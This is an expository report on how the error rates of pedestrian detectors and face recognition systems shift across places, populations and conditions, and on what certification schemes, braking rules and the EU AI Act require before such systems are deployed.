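Some of the jump in the middle column comes from CityPersons being harder, since these detectors miss 9 to 16 percent there even when trained on it. Most of the jump comes from the training data. The Caltech set contains only 1,273 different people and averages about one person for every three images.

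The ranking of the detectors also changed. BGCNet, CSP and ALFNet, which were designed for pedestrians, beat the general-purpose Cascade R-CNN when tested on the dataset they were trained on, but lost to it on both transfers. The winner of the Los Angeles benchmark would therefore have been the wrong detector for Germany. Hasan and colleagues blame design choices that fit the popular benchmarks too closely, such as fixed box proportions.

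Varied training data lowered the average miss rate more than local data did. Cascade R-CNN, trained first on a large mix of surveillance and street images and then on European streets, had a miss rate of 2.5 percent on Caltech's Los Angeles images without training on any of them, lower than every detector that was trained on them. But on small, distant pedestrians its miss rate was 9.9 percent, against 7.4 percent for the version trained locally.

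These figures probably understate the effect of moving a detector to a new place, because testers choose a new threshold for each dataset, whereas a car keeps its original threshold.

These detectors are now old, and people usually hope that foundation models, very large networks trained on broad collections of data, will have trained on enough varied data to work anywhere. *Beyond Boundaries* (2025) tested one of them, Grounding DINO, on German street scenes with simulated fog. Without any extra training, it averaged a precision of 34.3 percent over eight object classes, against 29.6 for an ordinary detector trained on clear versions of the scenes. But it did worse on people (33.4 percent against 38.9) and much worse on riders (16.7 against 39.3). Labelling rules may explain part of the gap, because the dataset separates "rider" from "person" and a general model would not necessarily do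 so.

Combining the foundation model with the ordinary detector and adapting the pair to the foggy scenes raised the score on people to 48.8 percent, but an earlier adaptation method had reached 48.3 percent. For this task, adapting to the new conditions mattered more than starting from a broader model. Because the fog was simulated, the size of the gain may not carry over to real fog.

### Thresholds that don't transfer

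A face verifier's threshold is supposed to produce a chosen false match rate. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports a test of whether it does. The US Department of Homeland Security ran vendors' systems, which compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document, at a target of one false match in 10,000, then measured the rate on people the vendors had not seen.

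With randomly paired impostors, five of 14 systems came close to the intended false match rate, four made at least three times as many false matches as intended, and five made less than a third as many. When the impostor had the same gender and race as the victim and a similar age, ten systems were too permissive and two came close. The testers said that, as a rule of thumb, matching impostors this way raises the false match rate about tenfold. The higher rate is more relevant to fraud, because a thief who steals documents can choose one whose owner looks roughly similar.

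The same effect makes the false match rate depend on who uses the system. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) reports results for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35, at a single threshold with a nominal false match rate of 1 in 33,000. The measured rate was about 1 in 24,000 when both men were born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana. At the same threshold, an airport in Accra would therefore have a false match rate between local men of this age about 15 times as high as an airport in Warsaw.

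Age and sex widen the gap. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the top-ranked algorithm of March 2025 falsely matched about one pair in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 among West African women over 65. The ratio between these rates is unstable because both are estimates and the smaller groups have less data. Cameras and labelling errors may also differ between countries. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the Federation that in practice the difference between racial groups is a factor of about 1.5. But in NIST's independent measurements, even the top ten algorithms averaged a factor of 23 between West Africans and Eastern Europeans.

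In a search, error rates also depend on the make-up of the gallery. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives an example in which searches for East Asian women returned false positives about 200 times as often as searches for European women. The gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European ones. If nearly all false matches pair people from the same group, the gallery accounts for a factor of about 3.4 and the algorithm for the remaining factor of about 60. NIST warns that a different gallery would give a different ratio.

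Cameras can also change the error rates at a given threshold. Blur and shadow mostly cause false non-matches, but a picture unlike anything in the training data can cause false matches. Grother shows a 32-by-24-pixel image that scores highly against a different person, and a chart in which both false matches and false non-matches increase as the head turns away from the camera.

Misses also vary between populations, though usually less. The large exception is young people, whose faces change quickly. In results Grother presents for a 2024 algorithm, searches missed 15.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men whose stored photo was taken ten years earlier, when they were young teenagers. The algorithm did best on people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60.

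### UK police tests

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, has tested several police systems on one set of volunteers. Its 2023 tests covered software used by London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*, false positives increased at lower thresholds, and were more common among Black people by a statistically significant margin at those thresholds.

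The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) examined the software that police across the UK use to search custody photos in the Police National Database. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, in a gallery of about 180,000 custody photos with equal numbers from six groups. With no threshold, the right person came first in 99.9 percent of searches. The threshold changed the picture:

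| Threshold | Right person found | False candidate, everyone | False candidate, Black women | False candidate, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

The false-candidate columns count searches for people who weren't in the gallery. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so the true rate behind the measured 9.9 percent could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 15 percent, but even 5 percent is far above the rate for white women.

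The laboratory also reweighted its results to match the mix of people whom police arrest. When equal numbers were searched from each group, 34 percent of searches at the 0.70 threshold returned a false candidate. After reweighting, the figure was 13 percent, because 69 percent of those arrested are white men, for whom errors are rarer. Black women made up 1 percent of the arrests but still accounted for 9 percent of the top-ranked false candidates after reweighting.

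Reweighting corrected the mix of people in the test, but the photos and gallery still differed from those in police searches. The volunteers' photos were mostly sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas police often search with CCTV stills. The real database holds about 19 million photos, more than 100 times as many as the test gallery. If the false positive rate grows in proportion to the gallery, as the laboratory assumes for small rates, the 0.2 percent rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 20 percent. The test is good evidence that the software performs differently across groups, but weak evidence of how often a real search produces a false candidate.

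Tests of live systems, which compare passers-by with a watchlist, get closer to field conditions. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) draws on 401 volunteers who had walked past police cameras about ten times each, mixed into real crowds in London and Cardiff. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised 89 percent of passes overall. In Oxford Street it recognised 84 percent on one day, 91 percent a week later and 85 percent two days after that. Every day was sunny. Different volunteers attended on different days, which explains some of the variation, but a force that tested on only one day would have had a misleading idea of how the system would perform on the next.

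At a threshold of 55, the system raised seven false alerts, too few to compare between groups. All were for Black or Asian volunteers, and five were for one Black woman. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups and, by its criteria, counted the system as equitable at that threshold. At a threshold of 50, the system raised 21 false alerts, and the difference between groups was statistically significant.

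Small tests are more likely to meet that criterion. A stricter threshold protects people by reducing false alerts for everyone, but it can leave the laboratory with too few false alerts to detect a difference between groups. Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none. Of the groups tested, Black women had the highest false alert rate at every threshold from 45 to 60.

### Wrong matches and wrongful arrests

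By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US after a false face match, mostly of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This count can't be converted to an error rate, because nobody publishes how many searches lead to arrests nationwide and some wrongful arrests never become public.

An algorithm that returns a fixed number of candidates does so even when the culprit isn't in the database. Every candidate is then wrong, and Grother points out that the false alarm rate is 100 percent by design. Whether an innocent person gets arrested depends on what investigators do with the list. A lower false match rate wouldn't change this, because without a threshold the list stays the same length.

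In several cases, police made clear mistakes in using face recognition. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams over a theft without checking his alibi. They had run a search on a shadowed video still, then asked an employee of the shop's insurer, who had not witnessed the theft, to pick him out of a set of photos. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although footage showed the suspect was not pregnant.

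Other cases are harder to blame on careless officers. New York's police rules treat a match only as a lead, and officers had the victim view a line-up before they arrested Trevis Williams. She picked him, though he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. A line-up is weak confirmation after a face search because the software has already selected someone who resembles the culprit from a very large number of people, so a witness may well make the same mistake.

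Human review has the same weakness. According to the Federation's report, algorithms tend to fail on pairs that people also find hard, and adding a person's judgement sometimes lowers accuracy. Reviewers can catch a match that other evidence contradicts, but only if they look for that evidence.

Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, mainly in areas where most residents were not white. It enrolled poor-quality pictures, and staff followed, searched and expelled customers because of false matches. The company had no means of noticing the algorithm's errors because it did not test the system's accuracy before or after installing it and did not train staff to expect false alerts.

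### Estimating errors without labels

When a system moves to a new place, collecting new images is usually easy, but labelling them takes more work, so engineers look for ways to estimate the error rate without labels. No method can do this from images alone without making assumptions. For example, a picture of thick fog looks the same whether or not someone is standing just beyond the camera's range, so the picture can't show whether the detector missed a person.

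One way to estimate the error rate in a new place is to use the detector's own scores. The scores are calibrated if, for example, 95 percent of the regions that score 0.95 contain a person. In that case, 1,000 regions with that score should include about 50 false alarms. But engineers establish calibration on the old data, and it tends to fail when conditions change. The method also can't count people the detector drew no box around.

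Comparing two detectors can reveal some of each one's misses, the same way ecologists count fish in a lake. Suppose that in one week a camera finds 950 people, a lidar finds 900, and 860 appear in both lists. The lidar's list is a sample of the people present, and the camera found 860 of those 900, so the camera's miss rate is about 4.4 percent and the total number of people is about 994.

This estimate is valid only if the camera and the lidar miss people independently and neither raises false alarms. Together they found 990 people, and the estimate implies that both missed about four more. If a shared cause, such as a parked van, hid 30 people from both sensors instead, the camera's true miss rate was 6.9 percent. The estimate is too low whenever the sensors tend to miss the same people, and those are the cases where a car most needs an accurate one.

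### Guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guaranteed limit on how often people score below it. For example, testers collect the detector's scores for 999 people, sort them and place the threshold at the tenth-lowest. If the next person comes from the same source as the 999, that person's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes scores from at least 9,999 people.

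The guarantee holds for any detector, though a bad one will have a low threshold and many false alarms. It covers only people like those in the calibration set, so it does not hold for a new mix. In the earlier example, a threshold that gives a miss rate of 0.83 percent on the test mix gives 3.05 percent in the new city. Even in the original city, the 0.83 percent is an average that includes a miss rate of 20 percent in fog.

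Engineers can reweight the calibration scores to match the new mix, but this has the same requirements as any other reweighting. They can also set a separate threshold for each condition, but then the car has to recognise the condition, which the real-weather tests described earlier showed is difficult. Without such repairs, the error rate can exceed the guaranteed level by as much as the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions, so the guarantee offers no protection against untested conditions.

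### Alarms for changed inputs

A drift alarm compares incoming data with the test data and warns the operator when they differ. Suppose a fleet logs 200 encounters a day and the alarm sounds on any day when seven or more happen in fog. If 1 percent of encounters are foggy and each is independent, there will be fewer than two false alarms a year on average. If the share rises to 10 percent, the alarm will almost certainly sound on the first day. But fog comes in spells, so the operator would have to compare whole weeks or seasons to avoid an alarm on every foggy morning.

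A drift alarm detects changes in the inputs, which may or may not change the error rate. A harmless update to the camera's software can set it off. If the right answer changes but the inputs don't, the alarm doesn't go off. It also misses very rare conditions, because one that affects one encounter in 10,000 would turn up about once in 50 days. Drift alarms are useful for deciding when to collect new labels, but they can't replace the labels.

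### Resetting the threshold locally

An operator can measure a face matcher's false match rate on site with almost no labelling, because two travellers with different passports are nearly always different people. Comparing 500 travellers with each other gives 124,750 pairs, and a system with a claimed false match rate of 1 in 10,000 should match about 12 of them. If it matches 120, the threshold is too low for this population. Twins and people with two identities will add a few apparent errors, and the pairs aren't independent, but a tenfold difference would still stand out.

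False non-matches are harder to measure locally than false matches, because measuring them requires pairs known to show the same person. An operator who raises the threshold therefore sees the drop in false matches more clearly than the rise in false non-matches. When no demographic data is available, the DHS testers suggest aiming for a false match rate ten times lower than the real target, which will turn away more honest users.

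A higher threshold can also move the harm from one group to another. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the police database software, a threshold of 0.90 eliminated false candidates for everyone, but the software then failed to find 13.1 percent of the Black people who were in the gallery, against 2.1 percent of the Asian people. Using a separate threshold for each group is difficult because, as NIST notes, a system usually can't adjust itself to whoever is in the photo.

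According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, British police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the database search was biased, and their national council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the order the next month, after forces complained of too few leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned any candidate had fallen from 56 percent to 14 percent.

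The data regulator did not hear of the problem until late 2025, according to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that police were running a 2020 version of the software, which its maker had since updated several times. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that a trained user and an investigating officer check every candidate, and that the government has bought a replacement algorithm that can run at settings with no significant difference between groups.

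The laboratory figures did little to predict how many leads would disappear. On the volunteers' photos, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 percent of true matches, though the forces have not said which thresholds they used. Some of the leads lost in practice were false matches, as intended. The police had no labels for their own searches, so they could not tell how many of the other lost leads had pointed to the right person.

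## What do today's certificates and safety rules require?

Most buyers can't test a face verifier or a car's automatic brakes themselves, so they rely on certificates and safety rules. The amount of evidence behind these varies widely. Before FIDO certifies a phone's face verifier, a laboratory tries to spoof it 2,100 times. US carmakers certify their own automatic braking systems, and the government's rule doesn't specify how many test runs a car must pass.

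### FIDO's pass marks

The FIDO Alliance certifies fingerprint and face verifiers at four levels. The number in the level's name sets the limit on successful spoofs, and a plus sign means a larger test of accuracy.

| | Level 1 | Level 1+ | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the accuracy test | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
| False accept rate below | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
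| False reject rate below | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Successful attacks, per type, at most | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |

One passage of the requirements instead assigns the 1 in 10,000 limit to levels 2 and 2+, but the crew sizes are consistent only with the table.

At levels 1 and 2, the vendor must also support a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 with its own test on at least 245 people. The laboratory checks that its results are consistent with the claim. Its 25 people yield 6,000 comparisons, so a single false accept would give a rate of 1 in 6,000 and contradict the claim. But a verifier with a true rate of 1 in 5,000, twice the claimed rate, has about a 30 percent chance of producing no false accepts in the laboratory's test, even if the comparisons are independent.

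The false accept rate covers one enrolled finger. Someone who enrols five fingers gives a stranger roughly five chances of being falsely accepted, so FIDO lets a vendor certify several fingers only if the combined rate stays within 1 in 10,000. For five fingers, the vendor needs a rate of 1 in 50,000 per finger and must support it with its own test on at least 550 people.

For the spoof test, 15 people enrol and the laboratory builds one artefact of each person for each of 14 attack types. It designs at least four of the types for the product under test. It then makes ten attempts with each artefact, or 150 per type. At the stricter limit, a product passes if no type succeeds in more than 10 of its 150 attempts.

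FIDO judges each type of artefact separately, but it doesn't apply the confidence bound it uses for false accepts. Ten successful attacks in 150 independent attempts would be compatible with a true rate of about 9 percent at the same 80 percent confidence. But the attempts aren't independent, because they come from only 15 artefacts. If one person's mask worked every time and the other 14 never did, the product would still pass.

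The laboratory also has to give the vendor the recipes and materials for the attacks well before the test. This makes the test fairer and easier to repeat, but it lets the vendor tune its product to those recipes, so a FIDO pass is better evidence about known attacks than about new ones. NIST discouraged such tuning by keeping its attack types secret.

FIDO has changed its limits on attack success rates several times. An early draft from 2018 allowed up to 20 percent for most attack types and up to 50 percent for the rest. The 2020 edition cut the limit to 7 percent, and the 2021 edition added the 15 percent level. Comparing two certificates therefore requires checking which edition each product passed.

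A newer FIDO programme covers remote identity checks, which compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document. Its higher level requires a false accept rate below 1 in 3,000, tested on 100 people. No attack type may succeed more than 7 percent of the time, and the success rate across all types may not exceed 4 percent. The vendor only has to document its protections against injected video, and the laboratory checks the document without attempting an injection.

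### FIDO's environment rule

FIDO requires vendors to describe the environment they expect their product to work in, and each certificate names the environment in which the laboratory tested it. But the laboratory doesn't have to test an environment that would only cause more false rejections, because FIDO cares mainly about keeping impostors out. A phone owner whose face doesn't scan in bright sun can type a PIN instead.

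That reasoning is weaker for a remote identity check, where a rejected applicant may have no other way to gain access. A laboratory may skip conditions such as near darkness, in which one commercial liveness check flagged 66 percent of honest volunteers on one phone model. FIDO also pools results across the conditions it does vary, so the results don't show the error rate for any one condition.

A certificate shows the level and the attack limit for that level, but not the rates the laboratory measured. Those go into a report that only the vendor may share, so a buyer who sees only "Level 2" can't tell whether the worst attack type succeeded ten times or never.

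### Why "ISO Level 2" is not an ISO pass mark

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for spoof testing, defines the error rates and how to report them but sets no limit on them. A universal limit would be hard to justify, since results vary between laboratories and the acceptable rate depends on the use. A higher rate is acceptable for a phone that locks after five failures than for an unattended cash machine.

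Vendors nevertheless advertise results at "Level 1" or "Level 2". The levels usually refer to a laboratory's own test plan. iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022), from a US laboratory that tests many such products, gives these figures:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical artefacts | Photos, paper masks, short videos on a screen | Silicone, latex or resin masks, 3D animation |
| Material cost per attack type | Up to $30 | Up to $300 |
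| Attack types | 6 | 5 |
| Presentations, liveness check only | 900 | 750 |
| Presentations, whole system | 360 | 300 |
| Successful attacks allowed | None | 1% |

A higher level means a better-equipped attacker, and a product has to pass Level 1 first. If a test has 900 presentations split evenly over six types and none succeeds, this bounds the success rate for each type at about 2 percent, provided the presentations are independent. A whole system gets only 60 presentations per type, which raises the bound to about 5 percent. Level 2 allows 1 percent of 750 presentations to succeed, or at most seven. If iBeta pools the results across types, all seven successes could come from one type of mask, a success rate of nearly 5 percent for that type.

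FIDO's 7 percent limit is higher than iBeta's, but FIDO uses 14 attack types, so a product that stops all six types of cheap artefact might still fail on one of the others. A product might also pass FIDO with eight successful attacks from one type of photo, even though the first would be enough to fail iBeta's Level 1.

iBeta measures how often a product rejects honest users, but the two levels set no limit on it. Nor do they specify lighting, distance or phone model. On these figures, a liveness check that turned away a third of honest customers could pass. Accuracy is a separate service, for which iBeta requires a false accept rate of 0.01 percent and a false reject rate of 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

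iBeta tells clients that a product can't become "ISO certified" through its spoof tests, and that NIST, which accredits the laboratory, forbids such claims. The client gets a letter that specifies the type of test and the configuration tested. iBeta publishes its accuracy letters only if the client agrees, so buyers can't count the products that failed.

### The draft European specification for face recognition

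European standards bodies have begun writing tests for particular uses of face recognition. The final draft of CEN's *Personal identification* (2026), the fifth part of the CEN/TS 18212 series on biometric products, went to a vote of national standards bodies in January 2026. Until CEN adopts it, nobody may cite it as a technical specification.

The draft divides testing into interoperability, performance and vulnerability. The performance tests vary the background, camera and reference photo, and check whether the product can tell lookalikes apart. "Extended" tests vary the lighting and the user's facial expression, angle and appearance. Vulnerability testers use still images, videos, cheap and advanced masks, make-up and injected data. They can also attack enrolment, for example with a morph, which blends two people's faces and may match both.

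Six annexes adapt the tests to different uses, such as identity checks by video call or access to a building. The annex for enrolling in a digital identity wallet includes the lookalike test, but the annexes for video calls, for using the wallet afterwards and for building access omit it. Lookalikes matter in those settings too. US government testers found that false matches rose about tenfold when impostors had the same age, sex and race as the person they were compared with. The building-access annex also omits the injection test, which is more reasonable because an attacker at a door can't easily replace the camera's signal.

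The draft covers lighting and appearance more fully than FIDO does. None of its listed tests is devoted to long range, bad weather or ageing since enrolment.

### The US braking rule

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for pedestrians. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires the system to work at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h (6 and 45 mph). The top speed in the track tests is slightly lower. In each test, the car must warn the driver and then avoid touching a dummy without the driver braking.

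| What the dummy does | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crosses from the right, to the middle of the car | 10–60 km/h | Day, dark with low beams, dark with high beams |
| Adult crosses from the right, to a quarter of the car's width | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Adult runs in from the left | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child walks out from behind two parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult stands in the road, facing away | 10–55 km/h | Day, dark with low beams, dark with high beams |
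| Adult walks along the road, away from the car | 10–65 km/h | Day, dark with low beams, dark with high beams |

The table contains 12 combinations of movement and light, and the tester may choose any speed within each range. The rule doesn't specify how many runs to make, and any contact is a failure. Carmakers petitioned over the no-contact requirement and the number of runs, but in November 2024 NHTSA made only a few minor changes and denied their other requests.

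A legal duty of "no contact" is stricter than any error rate, but passing the tests may prove little. A car that hits the dummy in one run out of 20 has a 54 percent chance of passing one run of each of the 12 combinations. Twelve runs without contact would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the car's average failure rate is below about 22 percent. Carmakers still need a very low failure rate to be sure of passing, because NHTSA can test again at another speed.

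Current cars seem far from passing all six dark tests. AAA found that the cars it tested avoided a dummy in 60 percent of night runs. A car with that success rate in each of the six tests would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing them all if it ran each one once.

The rule leaves out many of the conditions in which detectors do worst. The tests take place on a dry road, between 0 and 40 °C, with clean sensors and no rain, snow, fog or smoke. Testers don't drive towards a low sun. The tests with a child dummy and the only test with a hidden pedestrian take place only by day.

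Daytime tests need at least 2,000 lux on the road surface and dark tests allow at most 0.2 lux, so the rule also requires no tests at dusk or on lit streets. That gap matters because more street light sometimes made braking worse in the IIHS tests.

The rule has two tests for false alarms, both in daylight at 80 km/h. The car drives over a steel plate in one and between two parked cars in the other, and its automatic braking may not add 0.25 g or more of deceleration in either. Neither test includes bridges or overhead signs, although truck drivers have complained that overpass shadows set off their brakes. Passing both tests is therefore weak evidence that a car won't brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

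The system must also warn the driver when a malfunction or blocked sensor degrades its performance. The rule doesn't clearly require a warning when the sensors are clean but the fog is too thick to see through.

### A rule that is not yet in force

The braking rule is due to apply to cars built from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers. It cited the trouble that 2025 model-year cars had avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is still taking public comments on the proposal, although its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final.

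US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no authority approves a model before sale. Land Line quotes NHTSA's concern that manufacturers may be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles under the current compliance date for FMVSS 127, the automatic emergency braking rule. An industry group challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposed delay unnecessary and dangerous, according to the journalist Jerry Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026).

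### Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol

A car with a poor Euro NCAP rating can still go on sale. The 2026 protocol uses a grid of speeds and impact points for each scenario. The manufacturer predicts the car's performance in every cell, and Euro NCAP checks some randomly chosen cells on a track, as Perez and colleagues explain in their study of the protocol's effect on sensors.

Random checks can cover a large grid with few tests because the manufacturer doesn't know which predictions Euro NCAP will test. They catch widespread exaggeration more reliably than isolated errors. If 5 percent of a manufacturer's predictions were wrong, ten random checks would have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

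The protocol then adds two groups of "robustness layers". The first varies the target's movement or the driver's behaviour before the crash, and Euro NCAP generally verifies these layers on a track. The second tests the sensors against darkness (1 lux), glare, roadside clutter, targets of unusual appearance, rain, fog, ice and dirt, often using data from public roads instead of a track test.

Rain and fog are therefore part of the assessment, unlike in the US rule, but Perez and colleagues describe this layer as checking whether the braking function remains available in bad weather. A system could stay switched on in fog and still miss a pedestrian. Ordinary driving provides little evidence of such misses, because the car is seldom about to hit a pedestrian. The final star rating combines many tests, so a buyer can't work out the miss rate in fog, or even at night, from the stars.

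Carmakers also have a standard for developing safety-related AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. Developers who follow it must derive safety requirements for a learned component, manage their training and test data against those requirements, build an argument that the component is safe, and monitor it in use. The standard sets no maximum miss rate and no list of weather conditions. An auditor can use it to check how a company works, but a company could follow it and still produce a detector that performs badly in fog, as long as the company excluded fog and justified the exclusion.

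### Safety sensors on machines

Factory sensors that protect people are approved differently. A laser scanner beside a robot has to detect any object above a certain size in the danger zone and stop the machine, whether or not it recognises the object as a person. Under IEC 61496, the main international standard for such sensors, testers check this with simple objects. To represent a leg, they typically use a black cylinder 70 millimetres across that reflects only 1.8 percent of the light, much like dark corduroy.

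For laser scanners, the standard requires a detection probability of at least 1 − 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so the scanner may miss the cylinder about three times in ten million. By the rule of 3, showing this by testing alone would take more than ten million trials without a miss. Manufacturers instead measure how much the scanner's distance readings vary and add a safety margin of about five standard deviations. This calculation is credible because the physics of a laser pulse returning from a black cylinder is well understood. Engineers have no comparable model of how a neural network's score varies with clothing, posture and background.

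The sensor also receives a performance level from "a" to "e", defined in ISO 13849-1. Level d, common for guarding robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. This limit covers faults such as a broken component, on the assumption that a working sensor detects people. A learned detector can miss someone while all its parts work, so a good performance level for the hardware wouldn't show that the detector is safe.

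A scanner with a dirty window has to stop the machine, which is usually safe in a factory, but when a car shuts off its automatic braking in snow, the driver continues without it.

IEC 61496 was written mainly for indoor machinery, and it doesn't fit every new type of sensor. IEC TS 62998 is meant to fill such gaps, including outdoor use and combinations of sensors. The manufacturer has to state the conditions of use, analyse how the surroundings affect detection and show that the uncertainty is small enough for the intended performance class. The analysis has to cover rain and fog only if the manufacturer includes them in the stated conditions.

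Neither document bans learned detectors, but both require evidence that is hard to produce for them. Older camera systems avoided this difficulty. SafetyEYE, which the German company Pilz developed to guard robots, monitored a three-dimensional zone and reacted to anything that entered it, human or not. A designer who wants to use a neural network can keep a conventional scanner for the emergency stop and use the network to slow the machine earlier. An error by the network wastes time, but the scanner still protects people.

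General safety standards have only begun to address learned components. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which many other standards build on, recommends against using AI to correct faults except in the least critical safety functions. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that offers guidance but provides no certificate, sorts AI components into three classes: those that existing safety standards can handle, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known.

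From January 2027 the EU's new Machinery Regulation will require an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A manufacturer might argue that this phrase does not cover a detector whose network no longer changes after training.

### The main schemes compared

| Scheme | Pass mark | Number of cases | Degraded conditions left out | What the buyer sees |
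|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO, Level 2+ | False accepts below 1 in 10,000, false rejects below 5%, attacks at most 7% per type | 245 people, 2,100 attacks | May skip any that only raise false rejections | Level, attack limit, environment tested |
| iBeta, Level 2 (2022) | Attacks at most 1% | 750 attacks, or 300 on a whole system | Light, distance and phone model not specified | Letter naming the test and configuration |
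| CEN draft for face recognition | Depends on the use | Depends on the use | No separate test of weather, long range or ageing | Not yet in use |
| US braking rule | No contact with the dummy | 12 combinations, number of runs not stated | Rain, snow, fog, frost, wet roads, low sun, dusk, street lighting | Carmaker's own certification |
| Euro NCAP 2026 | None, the car earns points | Random sample of the maker's predictions | Often no track test for rain, fog or dirt | Star rating |
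| IEC 61496, laser scanner | Misses at most 2.9 in 10 million | Calculated from measurements | Outdoor weather, unless the maker claims it | Performance level and detection range |

None of the biometric or vehicle schemes in the table requires a pass-or-fail test with a person or dummy in rain or fog.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates some of these systems as "high-risk". The biometric category includes remote identification, such as searching a crowd for people on a watchlist. It excludes verification that only confirms a claimed identity, such as unlocking a phone or passing an automated border gate, whatever the error rate. Cars mostly stay under their own approval laws.

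For high-risk systems, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but doesn't specify a number. The provider must choose metrics and thresholds that suit the system's purpose, test against them before sale and state the accuracy in the instructions. The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect the result and, where appropriate, performance on particular groups of people. Test data must reflect the place and population in which the system will run, as far as its purpose requires. The system must also withstand attempts to manipulate it, including inputs designed to make it fail.

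The Act therefore doesn't name any degraded condition that every provider must test. A provider could meet the duty on fog or darkness by testing the system in those conditions or by declaring that it isn't meant for them. Such a declaration helps only if the operator follows the instructions. For remote identification, at least two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there may be exceptions for police and border authorities.

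Technical standards were supposed to define "appropriate" in terms a laboratory can check. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covers quality management, which is about how a company organises its work, not how often its product makes errors.

The delay affects who checks the product. A provider of remote identification software may assess its own system if it follows the official standards in full. Without those standards, an outside body must assess the system, and that body has no agreed accuracy limits to apply.

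The Act's ban on police use of live face recognition in public places took effect in February 2025, with several exceptions. The requirements for high-risk biometric systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, largely because the standards weren't ready.

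## Can error statistics justify approval before deployment?

The AI Act leaves accuracy limits open, and a regulator setting them would have to know how low an error rate a manufacturer can prove before anyone uses the product. Engineers were arguing about this in the early 1990s, mainly over the software in aircraft and nuclear plants. Some hold that tests can justify approval when the required error rate is not too low and the conditions stay the same. Others reply that people expect far lower failure rates from life-critical systems than any test can demonstrate. Much of this disagreement disappears once each side states which error rate it means. Many safety engineers treat the error rate as one part of a longer argument that also covers the design, the limits on use and monitoring after release.

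### Modest targets in a stable setting

A statistical test works even if nobody understands how the system reaches its decisions, which is a great advantage with neural networks. The rule of 3 gives a valid limit on the error rate if the tester freezes the software, draws cases at random from the conditions of use and recognises every error.

Suppose a warehouse wants a person detector to slow its forklifts near staff, while a laser scanner still handles the emergency stop. The lighting never changes, and the operator can accept one missed person in 100 encounters. About 300 independent encounters without a miss would support the claim that the detector meets that limit. The tester can also include every employee, whereas a test on a public street can only sample the pedestrians a car might meet.

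Ashmore (2014), of the UK's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. He adds that a company that follows a standard without measuring reliability may miss chances to reduce risk, but accepts that measurement won't always be practical. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

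Whether an error-rate target is modest depends on how many decisions the system has to make. A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 may suit one warehouse, but a fleet of 1,000 cars that each have one dangerous encounter a day would miss about one person a day. The setting also has to stay stable, so the operator has to test again if the warehouse adds a night shift or issues new winter coats.

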